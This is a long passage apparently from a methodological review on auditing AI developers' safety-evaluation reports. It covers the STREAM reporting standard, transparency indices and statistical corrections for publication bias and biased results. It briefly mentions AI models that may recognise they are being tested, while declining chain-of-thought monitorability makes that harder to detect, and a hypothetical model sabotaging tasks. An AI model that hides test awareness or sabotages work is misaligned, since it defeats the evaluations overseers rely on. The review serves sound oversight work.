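*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited recent system cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three companies had published relevant results, but Anthropic defined some of the measures differently, which made comparison difficult. The audit also cites reports of a notable decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. If monitorability declines, the absence of remarks about being tested in a model's chain of thought becomes weaker evidence that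 the model believed the test was real. The audit's scores are rough, since two of its authors assigned them on a five-point scale that defined only 1 and 5, and did not analyse how well independent raters would agree.

### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice virology quiz measures knowledge of virology, but whether it measures the ability to help make a weapon depends on how much of that work requires such knowledge.

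Bean and colleagues looked for problems of this kind in papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. From 46,114 papers, they selected 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark, and 29 experts examined them. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

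All 445 papers had passed peer review, so a systematic reviewer can't assume that a published benchmark is valid. The exact percentages are less certain, because the average kappa was only 0.52 when a second expert coded 46 of the papers. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the figures describe language model benchmarks in general rather than safety tests.

An imperfect test can still support a conclusion in one direction. If a model fails a quiz that is much easier than the real work, it probably can't do the work, but passing doesn't show whether it can. McCaslin and colleagues give an imaginary example in which a developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert laboratory skill. A higher score would only mean that more testing was needed. Developers should explain this reasoning in their reports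 and include a sample question so that readers can judge the test's relevance.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM turns many of these disclosures into 28 criteria. Eight researchers wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers, but most of the criteria would also suit tests of hacking or other skills.

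| Category | Criteria | What the report should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The skill and threat that the test concerns; the scores that would show the skill to be present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; the origin and checking of the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for an automatic grader, the model, the process and any check against other graders |
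| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards in place; the techniques used to draw out ability |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | For a human comparison, who took part, how they scored and how the testers drew out their best work; otherwise, the reason for having none and an alternative comparison |
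| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what would disprove it; predictions about near-term performance; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only a stated minimum. The details must be in the report itself, even if the benchmark's original paper also gives them. A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about them.

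*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, full details of elicitation or the findings that would disprove its conclusion.

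Scores for individual tests were lower than these totals suggest. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest score for any single test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All three scorers had helped write STREAM, but two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies could challenge the results. The reports came out before the standard, so the scores don't measure how developers respond to it. But they show that better reporting was possible, since each company disclosed useful details that the others left out.

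### The transparency index and Evaluation Cards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures transparency more broadly, scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators that range from training data and energy use to whistleblower protection. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest at 14. A few of the indicators directly concern evaluations.

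| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of ability, published at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those tests | 2 |
| Tests of risk, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop since then does not necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators and left only nine unchanged. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies responded to the first drafts, so they partly reflect how much effort each company put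 into the exercise.

As with the checklists, the individual answers are more useful than the total, because a company could gain points by disclosing its water use and still say nothing about elicitation. The answers are also fairly reliable, since two scorers working independently agreed on 89.4% of them.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards record what has been disclosed about each result. Their reporting framework covers a test's design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. Each card identifies the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind a score. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The card also shows who reported the score and flags missing test settings, incomplete documentation and differences from other reported scores.

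Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Software fills in the cards from existing databases, so a blank may mean that the database missed a detail the developer published. A reviewer should check the original report before treating a blank as the developer's omission.

### Matching the claim to the disclosure

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the strength of a safety claim should depend on who can examine the evidence. Their proposed rules are for conference papers, but a reviewer could apply them to system cards.

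| Disclosure | Who can examine the evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | A claim with full ordinary support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Context or description only |

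Under this scheme, a company that showed its evidence to nobody could describe its experience with a model but could not use that evidence to claim that the model was safe enough to release. The rules apply to such judgements but not to plain benchmark scores. Authors would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it and the level of disclosure. They would also state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with what uncertainty. If they left out these details, the claim would be limited even if all the evidence were public.

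The main objection is that publishing a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that controlled disclosure does not require publication, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in private. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of an international network of government institutes agree evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but it lists what to share as an open question. In the UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, except for details such as weapons datasets and methods for defeating safeguards.

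A confidential panel could also leak the material or become too friendly with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, with fixed terms, access logs and a five-year ban on judging recent collaborators. These rules would reduce the risk of favouritism but shrink an already small pool of experts. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust that public transparency does.

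Resources are a harder problem. NeurIPS lacks the secure systems and legal agreements that controlled review needs, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit a trial to five papers per conference. They would start with a checklist, which takes minutes for most papers and perhaps several hours for those that make safety claims. A systematic reviewer with dozens of system cards could also start with a checklist, recording each card's level of disclosure without arranging private access.

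Companies might also respond by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that those that can't meet the standard can make narrower claims. This is their weakest reply, because companies already publish most of their safety claims in system cards and risk reports that no conference reviews. The scheme would have more effect if regulators and reviewers used it too.

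### "Poorly reported" and "wrong"

How thoroughly a report describes a test doesn't show whether the test is good. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report could satisfy STREAM even if its evaluations were badly flawed. The standard only ensures that outsiders have enough information to find the flaws.

In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model only with the company's earlier models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The company's scores may have been accurate, but readers of its report could not tell how worrying they were.

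OpenAI disclosed in its o3 report that a virology test asked for one correct choice per question. On that test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later used a harder format in which a model had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report knew the format but could still have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

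If reviewers combine reporting and soundness in one score, a company can gain by withholding details. Suppose two companies both test an early, weaker version of a model, and only one discloses it. A reviewer who marks down the disclosed fault and overlooks the missing detail will trust the less open company more. But treating every missing detail as a fault would also be a mistake, because the company may have done the work properly without reporting it.

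For these reasons, a reviewer should record what the company disclosed separately from whether the test was sound. Suppose the company that tested its filter in the earlier example had disclosed the following:

| Possible fault | What the company disclosed | Judgement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | One attempt per request, with no effort to evade the filter | Flawed | Filter looks too strong |
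| Leaked questions | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grader | Two experts checked every answer | Sound | Little |
| Version | Same model and filter as released | Sound | Little |
| Test recognition | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Relevance | Requests about chemistry only | Sound for chemistry | Unknown for biology |

The company might be able to resolve the two undisclosed items by answering an email, but to fix the elicitation it would have to rerun the test with people trying to get past the filter.

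## Statistical corrections for missing results

A reviewer can email a company about a detail missing from its system card, but cannot ask about a test they have never heard of. In medicine, psychology and economics, statisticians try to infer from the pattern among published results what the unpublished ones would have shown. They have several methods, each of which depends on assumptions about which results people hold back.

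### The trace that missing studies leave

Most of the methods look for a link between a study's result and its precision. Suppose that a safeguard has a true effect of 0.10, that many teams test it, and that only statistically significant results in its favour are published. A result is conventionally significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A large study with a standard error of 0.05 must therefore find an effect of about 0.10, which will happen roughly half the time, and the published large studies will average about 0.14. A small study with a standard error of 0.30 must find an effect of 0.59, which will happen only about 5% of the time, by luck, and the published small studies will average about 0.71. Publishing only significant results therefore exaggerates the effect far more in small studies than in large ones.

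Here are five invented studies of a safeguard:

| Study | Effect | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.175 | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| C | 0.325 | 0.15 | 2.17 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.83 |

The ordinary inverse-variance average is 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.30. Study A carries 69% of the weight.

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. If nothing is missing and the studies all measure the same thing, the points spread out evenly on both sides of the average towards the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. These five points shift to the right towards the bottom, and there are no small studies with low or negative effects.

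Egger's regression turns this impression into a test. It fits the line

effect / standard error = a + b × (1 / standard error),

where b estimates the effect and a measures the lean. In a symmetrical funnel, a is near zero. Here it is 1.5, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.1, so five studies are too few to rule out chance.

Reviewers who check for publication bias rely heavily on funnel plots. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) cites a survey of recent meta-analyses in leading medical journals, which found that 55% did not assess publication bias and 85% of the rest looked only at funnel plot asymmetry.

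### Estimates from the shape of the funnel

Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the funnel's symmetry. It estimates from the ranks of the results how many studies are missing on one side, removes that many of the most extreme studies from the other side, and recalculates the centre. It repeats these steps until the estimated number of missing studies stops changing, then puts the removed studies back along with an invented mirror image of each. In the example, it removes C, D and E, which moves the centre to 0.19. The mirror images have effects of 0.055, −0.02 and −0.17, and the average of all eight studies is also 0.19.

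PET, the precision-effect test, extends the trend to an imaginary study with no sampling error:

effect = b + a × standard error.

If each study is weighted by one over its squared standard error, this is equivalent to Egger's line, and b is the corrected estimate. The five invented studies lie exactly on the line 0.10 + 1.5 × standard error, so PET gives 0.10, less than half the ordinary average. A related method, PEESE, replaces the standard error in the equation with its square, which flattens the curve near zero, and gives 0.17.

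Statisticians usually combine the two as PET-PEESE. *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule, which is to use PEESE if the PET estimate differs from zero with a p-value below 0.10, and PET otherwise. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. In the example, a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the rule selects PET and the corrected estimate is 0.10. A one-sided test, which counts only results in the expected direction, gives 0.09, so the rule selects PEESE and the estimate is 0.17. The 95% interval around the PET estimate runs from about −0.05 to 0.25, which includes both zero and the uncorrected average.

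The gap between 0.22 and 0.10 could come from publication bias, but it could also come from chance or from weaker methods in the small studies, such as graders who know whether the safeguard is on. The effect may also really be larger in the small studies. Mathur gives the example of an expensive treatment that works best but that researchers can afford to test only in small trials. A small test of an AI safeguard might use requests that experts wrote by hand and that the model would answer without the safeguard, while a large one might use thousands of automatically generated requests that the model mostly refuses even without it. Both results could then be correct with no results missing, and a reviewer who adjusted the average to 0.10 would hide a real difference.

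### Models of the filter

Selection models describe the filter directly. In a simple version, journals publish every significant result in the expected direction, and publish other results only a fraction ω as often. Let P be the probability that a study of a given precision produces such a significant result. The share of significant results among the published studies is then

P / (P + ω × (1 − P)).

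For a study with a true effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.30, P is about 5%. If ω is 0.2, about 21% of published studies of this kind have significant results. The statistician finds the values of the average effect, the variation between studies and ω that together make the published results most probable. Only study E is non-significant, so the example provides almost no information about ω.

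*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) proposes two ways to estimate the probability of publication. The first compares published studies with systematic replications. If the replications are as precise as the originals and all of them are reported, the original estimates should be higher about as often as they are lower. If the originals are usually higher, and especially if many are just above the significance threshold, journals were selecting which results to publish. The second method uses only published studies and compares precise ones with imprecise ones, assuming that true effects do not depend on precision. Once the probabilities are known, each estimate can be adjusted so that it is as likely to be too high as too low.

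These methods can give different answers for the same data, which lets a reviewer choose the method whose answer they prefer. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which Bartoš and colleagues developed, instead averages over many models. Their version uses 36 models: 24 selection models, eight based on PET or PEESE, and four without publication bias. Half of the models in each group include a real effect. Each model's weight is its initial probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data, rescaled so the weights add up to one.

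Bartoš and colleagues tried the method on nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed to show that people can sense the future. An earlier version had only filters that treated positive and negative significant results alike, and the models that assumed a real effect predicted the data about 98 times better than those that didn't. When Bartoš and colleagues added filters that favoured positive results, this ratio fell to 1.9. When they also added PET and PEESE, it fell to 0.48, which is slight evidence against precognition. The full set of models is clearly better, but the example shows that averaging helps only if at least one of the models resembles the real filter.

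### The worst case

Mathur's method, which builds on work with the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, corrects for an assumed filter instead of estimating the real one. A study counts as affirmative if its result is significant and in the expected direction. If affirmative studies were three times as likely to appear as others, a reviewer could compensate by giving each of the others three times its normal weight. In the worst case, affirmative studies would be infinitely more likely to appear, so the reviewer would have to ignore them and run an ordinary meta-analysis of the non-affirmative studies.

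Mathur tested this on 99 trials of the atraumatic needle for spinal taps, whose tip parts tissue instead of cutting it. The risk ratio for headaches was 0.50 across all the trials and 0.71 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.79) across the 68 non-affirmative ones, so even an extreme filter could not account for all of the needle's benefit. For a class of cancer drugs, the hazard ratio (the rate of death or worsening disease relative to other treatments) rose from 0.82 to 1.03 with only the non-affirmative trials. The drugs' apparent benefit might therefore depend on missing studies, though real filters are rarely that severe. In a sample of meta-analyses from several sciences, the worst-case estimate had the same direction as the ordinary one in 66%, and its interval excluded zero effect in 25%.

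The method fails in the invented example because only study E is non-affirmative. The "worst case" estimate therefore comes from that study alone and is 0.55, with an interval from −0.04 to 1.14.

| Method | Estimate for the five invented studies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.22 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.19 |
| PEESE | 0.17 |
| PET | 0.10 |
| Non-affirmative studies weighted five times | 0.24 |
| Worst case | 0.55 |

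The worst-case method assumes that the published non-affirmative studies are typical of all non-affirmative studies. If study E was published only because its effect was unusually large for a non-significant result, 0.55 is also an overestimate.

### How accurate the corrections are

Statisticians can test a correction by simulating studies with a known true effect, hiding some of them and checking whether the correction recovers that effect. In 2019, Carter and colleagues simulated several levels of publication bias, questionable research practices and variation between studies, and found that no method consistently beat the others. They recommended reporting several methods and explaining the conditions under which each would fail. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) passes on similar advice to use selection models to explore different degrees of bias, not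 just to produce one adjusted figure. This advice is sound but can leave readers without an answer. *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) criticizes meta-analyses with many methods for often reaching no clear conclusion.

Simulated filters are also simpler than real ones. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven et al., 2019) used a more realistic test. It compared meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects with large, preregistered replications of the same effects by many laboratories. The estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15 effects, and those from the meta-analyses were almost three times as large on average.

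Bartoš and colleagues then ran 13 methods on the same 15 meta-analyses. The table shows some of the results. The typical error is the root mean square difference between a method's estimates and the replication results, mostly in standard deviations of whatever the study measured.

| Method | Estimate divided by replication's | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random-effects average | 2.59 | 0.31 |
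| Trim-and-fill (14 cases) | 2.32 | 0.26 |
| Three-parameter selection model | 2.19 | 0.25 |
| Andrews and Kasy, simpler version | 2.35 | 0.26 |
| Andrews and Kasy, fuller version (5 cases) | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| Robust Bayesian meta-analysis | 1.16 | 0.16 |

Trim-and-fill barely helped. PET-PEESE removed most of the average excess, but its estimates were still far off in individual cases. The fuller version of Andrews and Kasy's method performed very well on average but produced no estimate in ten of the 15 cases. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis performed best overall, though its own developers ran the test. It was also very conservative, with inconclusive results on whether the effect existed in 12 of the 15 cases.

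These rankings count every remaining difference from the replications as an error, which may be unfair. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, applied the worst-case method to 13 of the meta-analyses. In eight, the non-affirmative studies alone still gave a larger effect than the replication. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although Mathur and VanderWeele were both authors and had a stake in their method. The replications may have measured something slightly different. Two of the paper's authors had earlier repeated an experiment on how people learn categories and got an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, where the original reported 1.49. After they removed several small differences in the materials, they got 0.71. Small differences in prompts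 and software can change AI scores in the same way, so a lower independent result does not prove that a developer hid something.

The methods can also find bias where there is none. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) examined 27 sets of preregistered replications, in which results could not have affected publication. Three sets still showed moderate evidence of publication bias.

In the largest application so far, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) used robust Bayesian meta-analysis on more than 68,000 meta-analyses (*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*).

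| Field | Meta-analyses | Median probability of a real effect, before and after correction | Overestimation of effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67,386 | 38.0% → 29.7% | 1.62 times |
| Environmental science | 199 | 99.8% → 70.7% | 1.78 times |
| Psychology | 605 | 98.9% → 55.7% | 1.39 times |
| Economics | 327 | 99.9% → 29.7% | 2.16 times |

The drop in economics is so large partly because a typical meta-analysis there had 66 estimates, compared with five in medicine, and small biases in the individual estimates add up. Medicine's smaller drop may reflect trial registration and more standardised methods. It may also reflect the many outcomes, such as side effects, that researchers are not hoping to find significant.

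Bartoš and colleagues had no complete record of unpublished studies to check these figures against, and they warn that real differences between studies can produce the same patterns. The four fields also differ too much from one another for any one to provide a standard discount for a fifth, so dividing an AI developer's result by 1.62, the average for medicine, would be a mistake.

### Why developer evidence fits badly

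These corrections can be useful in AI research when many teams run comparable experiments. For example, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) applied robust Bayesian meta-analysis to experiments testing whether feedback improved the joint performance of people and AI. Developers' safety results come from a much smaller group, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and PET-PEESE is particularly unreliable with ten or fewer studies. *Exploring the impact of physical exercise regimens on health-related quality of life*, a review about patients recovering from cancer surgery, followed Cochrane's guidance and drew funnel plots only when it had more than ten studies.

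A reviewer could reach ten results by counting every test in every system card, or by adding outside studies. But tests of the same model aren't independent, because they share its quirks, and nor are tests by the same company, because they share its disclosure habits. *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis* extends the method to dependent results like these. This gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but it doesn't increase the number of companies in the review.

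Many developers also publish scores without standard errors. For a simple percentage, a reviewer who knows the number of questions can calculate one. A score of 94% on 200 independent questions has a standard error of

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

That leaves out variation from other sources, such as the choice of prompt. It also doesn't solve a larger problem: companies using the same benchmark test their models on the same number of questions. The precision of their results hardly varies except through the scores themselves, so there is no real funnel to examine.

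Scores with a floor or ceiling can produce a lopsided funnel plot even when no studies are missing. Suppose four companies each test a filter on 100 dangerous requests and publish everything. The models answer 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the requests, with standard errors of 1.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 percentage points. The standard error rises with the rate because a percentage near zero has little room to vary. PET corrects for this link as if missing studies had caused it, and gives a rate of −8%, which is impossible. Such a link doesn't always ruin the method. Correlations, which can't go above 1, have one too, but *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* found that PET-PEESE worked well under conditions typical of psychology. Safety scores are often much closer to their limits than those correlations are.

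The most serious mismatch is between the reasons these methods assume for withholding results and the reasons developers have. Selection models correct for results withheld because they missed the significance threshold, and funnel methods effectively assume that the largest studies are always published. A developer has little reason to publish a result just because it is significant or comes from a large study. If a model sabotaged 40 of 100 tasks in a test, the result would be highly significant, and the company might withhold it for that reason. A larger test would make the finding more embarrassing. Another company might withhold a reassuring result because it reveals a method to competitors. Neither decision would leave the kind of gap in a funnel plot that funnel methods are designed to detect.

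Andrews and Kasy's comparison with replications seems more promising, because independent evaluators already rerun many developers' benchmarks. If companies published only their lucky scores, the rerun scores would be lower on average. For well-known benchmarks, the average difference is close to zero, so there seems to be little selection of lucky scores. But reruns can't show whether a company chose benchmarks that favoured it.

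A reviewer could adapt the worst-case method by leaving out every result that favors the company and checking whether the rest still support the conclusion. It is reassuring if a filter looks effective even in the results that are unfavorable to its developer. However, companies may publish mildly unfavorable results and withhold severely unfavorable ones, in which case the estimate would no longer be a worst case.

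### Gaps that reviewers can see

Reviewers can do more with results that they know to be missing. Page, Sterne and colleagues, in *ROB-ME*, provide a tool for judging whether missing evidence has biased a meta-analysis. It has four steps:

1. Choose which pooled results to assess, preferably in the protocol.
2. Make a table of the eligible studies and the outcomes, and mark each result as available or missing, with the probable reason.
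3. Consider whether whole studies might be missing because of their results.
4. Answer eight questions, four about the known gaps and four about the unknown ones. An algorithm then proposes a verdict on the same scale as RoB 2.

Funnel plots and selection models can inform the last four questions. But Page and colleagues expect the known gaps to be the most useful to examine, because reviewers can estimate how much those gaps matter. They list several signs that researchers left out a result because of what it showed. The right-hand column below adapts these signs to AI with invented examples.

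| Sign in a medical study | Similar sign in a developer report |
|---|---|
| The methods mention an outcome that has no result | The card describes a sabotage test but gives no score |
| The text calls a result "not significant" without figures | The text reports "no concerning behaviour" without counts |
| One of two outcomes that researchers usually measure together is absent | The card gives the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocked, but not the share of harmless ones |
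| A combined outcome replaces the separate ones in the plan | One safety score replaces separate scores for biology, hacking and fraud |

The reviewer then asks whether the missing result could change the answer. If the missing results have a combined weight w and an average effect x, and the available ones have a weight W and an average m, the full average is

(W × m + w × x) / (W + w).

In the five-study example, W is 581 and m is 0.22. One unpublished test with no effect and a standard error of 0.04 would roughly halve the estimate. A developer that can run thousands of prompts in an afternoon could quite plausibly have run a test of that size, so a reviewer with reason to suspect one should not rate the average as low risk. A missing test with a standard error of 0.30 would make almost no difference to the estimate.

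ROB-ME is meant for comparisons of two treatments and works best for randomised trials, so reviewers would have to adapt it for a table of system cards. It can be used even when only one study has a result. Twelve reviewers, six of whom had tried the tool on their own work, commented on a draft. That is some evidence that people can use it, but it does not show that its verdicts are correct. ROB-ME does not cover cherry-picking among several versions of a published result, which RoB 2 and ROBINS-I cover instead.

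To find gaps in developer reports, reviewers need a list of the tests they expect to see. They can base it on the company's safety framework, its earlier system cards, rivals' cards for similar models and standards such as STREAM. They should write this list in advance, as with the list of websites to search. Then they can ask each company whether it ran the missing tests and, if so, why it didn't publish the results.

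A missing result is stronger evidence of a problem when the company was likely to have run the test. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 model releases would produce alarming results on some test and 800 would produce reassuring ones. Companies publish 40% of the alarming results they obtain and 95% of the reassuring ones. If they run the test for 90% of releases, the result will be missing for 128 alarming models and 116 reassuring ones, so a missing result raises the chance that a model is alarming from 20% to 52%. If they run it for only 30% of releases, a missing result raises the chance to just 24%. A missing result therefore matters more when the company promised the test or published its results for every previous model, because the company probably ran it.

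Registering tests in advance would expose many more of the gaps in reported results. Cochrane's *Introducing ROB-ME tool* advises reviewers to be less concerned about missing studies when they work from a set of studies known to have started, whatever the results, and more concerned in fields where researchers aren't expected to register their plans. An AI developer could give an outside body a dated list of its planned tests before running them, as sponsors do for drug trials. The list would give each test's model version, number of attempts, safeguards in place and the score that would count as alarming. Sensitive details could stay confidential as long as the public could see that the test existed.

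A company could still run private trials first and register only the tests it expected to pass. Models and methods also change quickly, so the list would need dated amendments. Benchmark hosts could reveal some private trials by publishing a log of every model version a company submits, including those whose scores it withholds. Chatbot Arena's organisers, for example, could have done this for Meta's 27 private versions.

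## Discounting results from an interested source

Reviewers who suspect that a published result is too favourable can adjust it instead of excluding it. They can estimate how far off it might be, correct for the error they expect, and give the result less weight to allow for the error they can't predict. Statisticians call this bias-adjusted meta-analysis.

### A bias with an average and a spread

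The method treats each result as a sum:

result = truth + bias + chance error.

Nobody knows the bias in a particular result, so the reviewer describes it with two numbers. The mean, μ, is the bias expected in a study of this kind, and the standard deviation, τ, expresses how unsure the reviewer is about that bias. The reviewer subtracts μ from the result and adds τ² to its variance, which reduces the weight of a study with standard error s from 1/s² to 1/(s² + τ²).

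Suppose that two teams measure how much more often a new model gives harmful answers than the model it replaces. The developer finds a difference of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.05. An independent team finds 0.30, with a standard error of 0.10. The ordinary weights are 400 and 100, and the pooled estimate is

(400 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.30) / 500 = 0.14.

Now suppose the reviewer believes that the developer understates the difference by 0.05 on average, with a spread of 0.15. The developer's figure rises to 0.15, and its weight falls to 1 / (0.05² + 0.15²) = 40. The pooled estimate becomes

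(40 × 0.15 + 100 × 0.30) / 140 ≈ 0.26.

The developer's share of the weight drops from 80% to 29%, and the 95% interval widens from (0.05, 0.23) to (0.09, 0.42). Other assumptions give other answers:

| Average understatement | Spread | Pooled estimate | Developer's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 29% |
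| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 10% |

Most of the change comes from the spread of the estimated bias. This helps in AI safety, where a developer may have reasons to exaggerate a danger as well as to play it down. A reviewer who can't tell the direction of the bias can set its average to zero and still discount the result because of the spread.

However many prompts a developer's test uses, its weight can't exceed 1/τ², which is 44 here, less than half the independent team's. More reports don't add much weight either if they share a bias. Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors*, derived limits on how much information trials at high risk of bias can add. Suppose the spread of 0.15 consists of a part that all developers' reports share, 0.12, and a part specific to each report, 0.09 (the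 squares add up to 0.15²). Ten reports as precise as the first would then have a combined weight of about 65, compared with 400 if their biases were unrelated.

The independent team may be biased too, perhaps because alarming results are easier to publish. If the reviewer assumes the team overstates the difference by 0.05, with a spread of 0.10, the pooled estimate falls from 0.26 to 0.21.

### How assessors put numbers on a bias

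*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) sets out a procedure for choosing the two numbers. Assessors first write a short protocol for an ideal version of each study, with the same aim but no faults. Differences between the real study and the ideal one are internal biases. Differences between the ideal study and the reviewers' question are external biases. If a developer tested an early version of a model with an unreliable grader, the grader would cause an internal bias and the choice of version would cause an external one.

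The assessors also decide whether each bias is additive or proportional. An additive bias shifts the result by an amount that doesn't depend on the true effect, while a proportional bias multiplies the true effect by some factor. If a tester's weak prompts bring out only half of a model's harmful behaviour, a measured difference of 0.10 should become 0.20, and its standard error should double.

Each assessor then marks a range that seems twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose this 67% range because people judge moderate ranges better than nearly certain ones. The midpoint of the range gives the average bias, and half the width gives the spread. An assessor who thought the developer's figure was probably between 0.20 too low and 0.10 too high would get the example's average understatement of 0.05 and spread of 0.15. An assessor can express complete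 distrust by marking a very wide range. *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, a later application of the method, explains that an assessor who considered studies of adults irrelevant to a question about children would do this, which would effectively give those studies zero weight.

Turner and colleagues tried the procedure on eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial, and many compared treated women with women from earlier years. The odds ratio, where a lower figure means a larger benefit, was 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46) before adjustment and 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) after adjustment for all biases. The adjustment barely changed the estimate but almost tripled its variance. The four assessors, who also wrote the paper, had marked their ranges separately,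 and their answers ran from 0.25 to 0.31.

The UK body that decides which treatments the health service should offer had relied on the two most relevant studies, which gave an odds ratio of 0.37 (0.21 to 0.65). A later analysis, *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, adjusted ten studies for bias and got 0.31 (0.17 to 0.56). The two intervals are about equally wide on the scale used for the calculation, so adding eight weaker studies didn't make the answer look more precise. However, the interval from the two studies was too narrow, because it was calculated as if neither study was biased.

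The procedure is slow. For each study, one person needed at least three hours to complete the checklist of possible biases, and marking the ranges took an hour, plus at least an hour of preparation. Reviewers could do this for the two or three results that a conclusion depends on, but not for every score in a system card.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

A company could reasonably object if its result lost most of its weight because of ranges that four people marked on a form. Reviewers can instead estimate the bias from data. Researchers can collect many meta-analyses, compare the trials at high and low risk of bias within each one, and use the average difference and its variation as the bias figures. Welton and colleagues built their model for estimates of this kind. But these figures describe a typical flawed trial rather than the one under review, so Rhodes, Savović and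 colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, proposed three ways to combine data with expert opinion. One merges the two in a single Bayesian calculation. In another, experts judge a trial after seeing the data-based estimates for similar trials.

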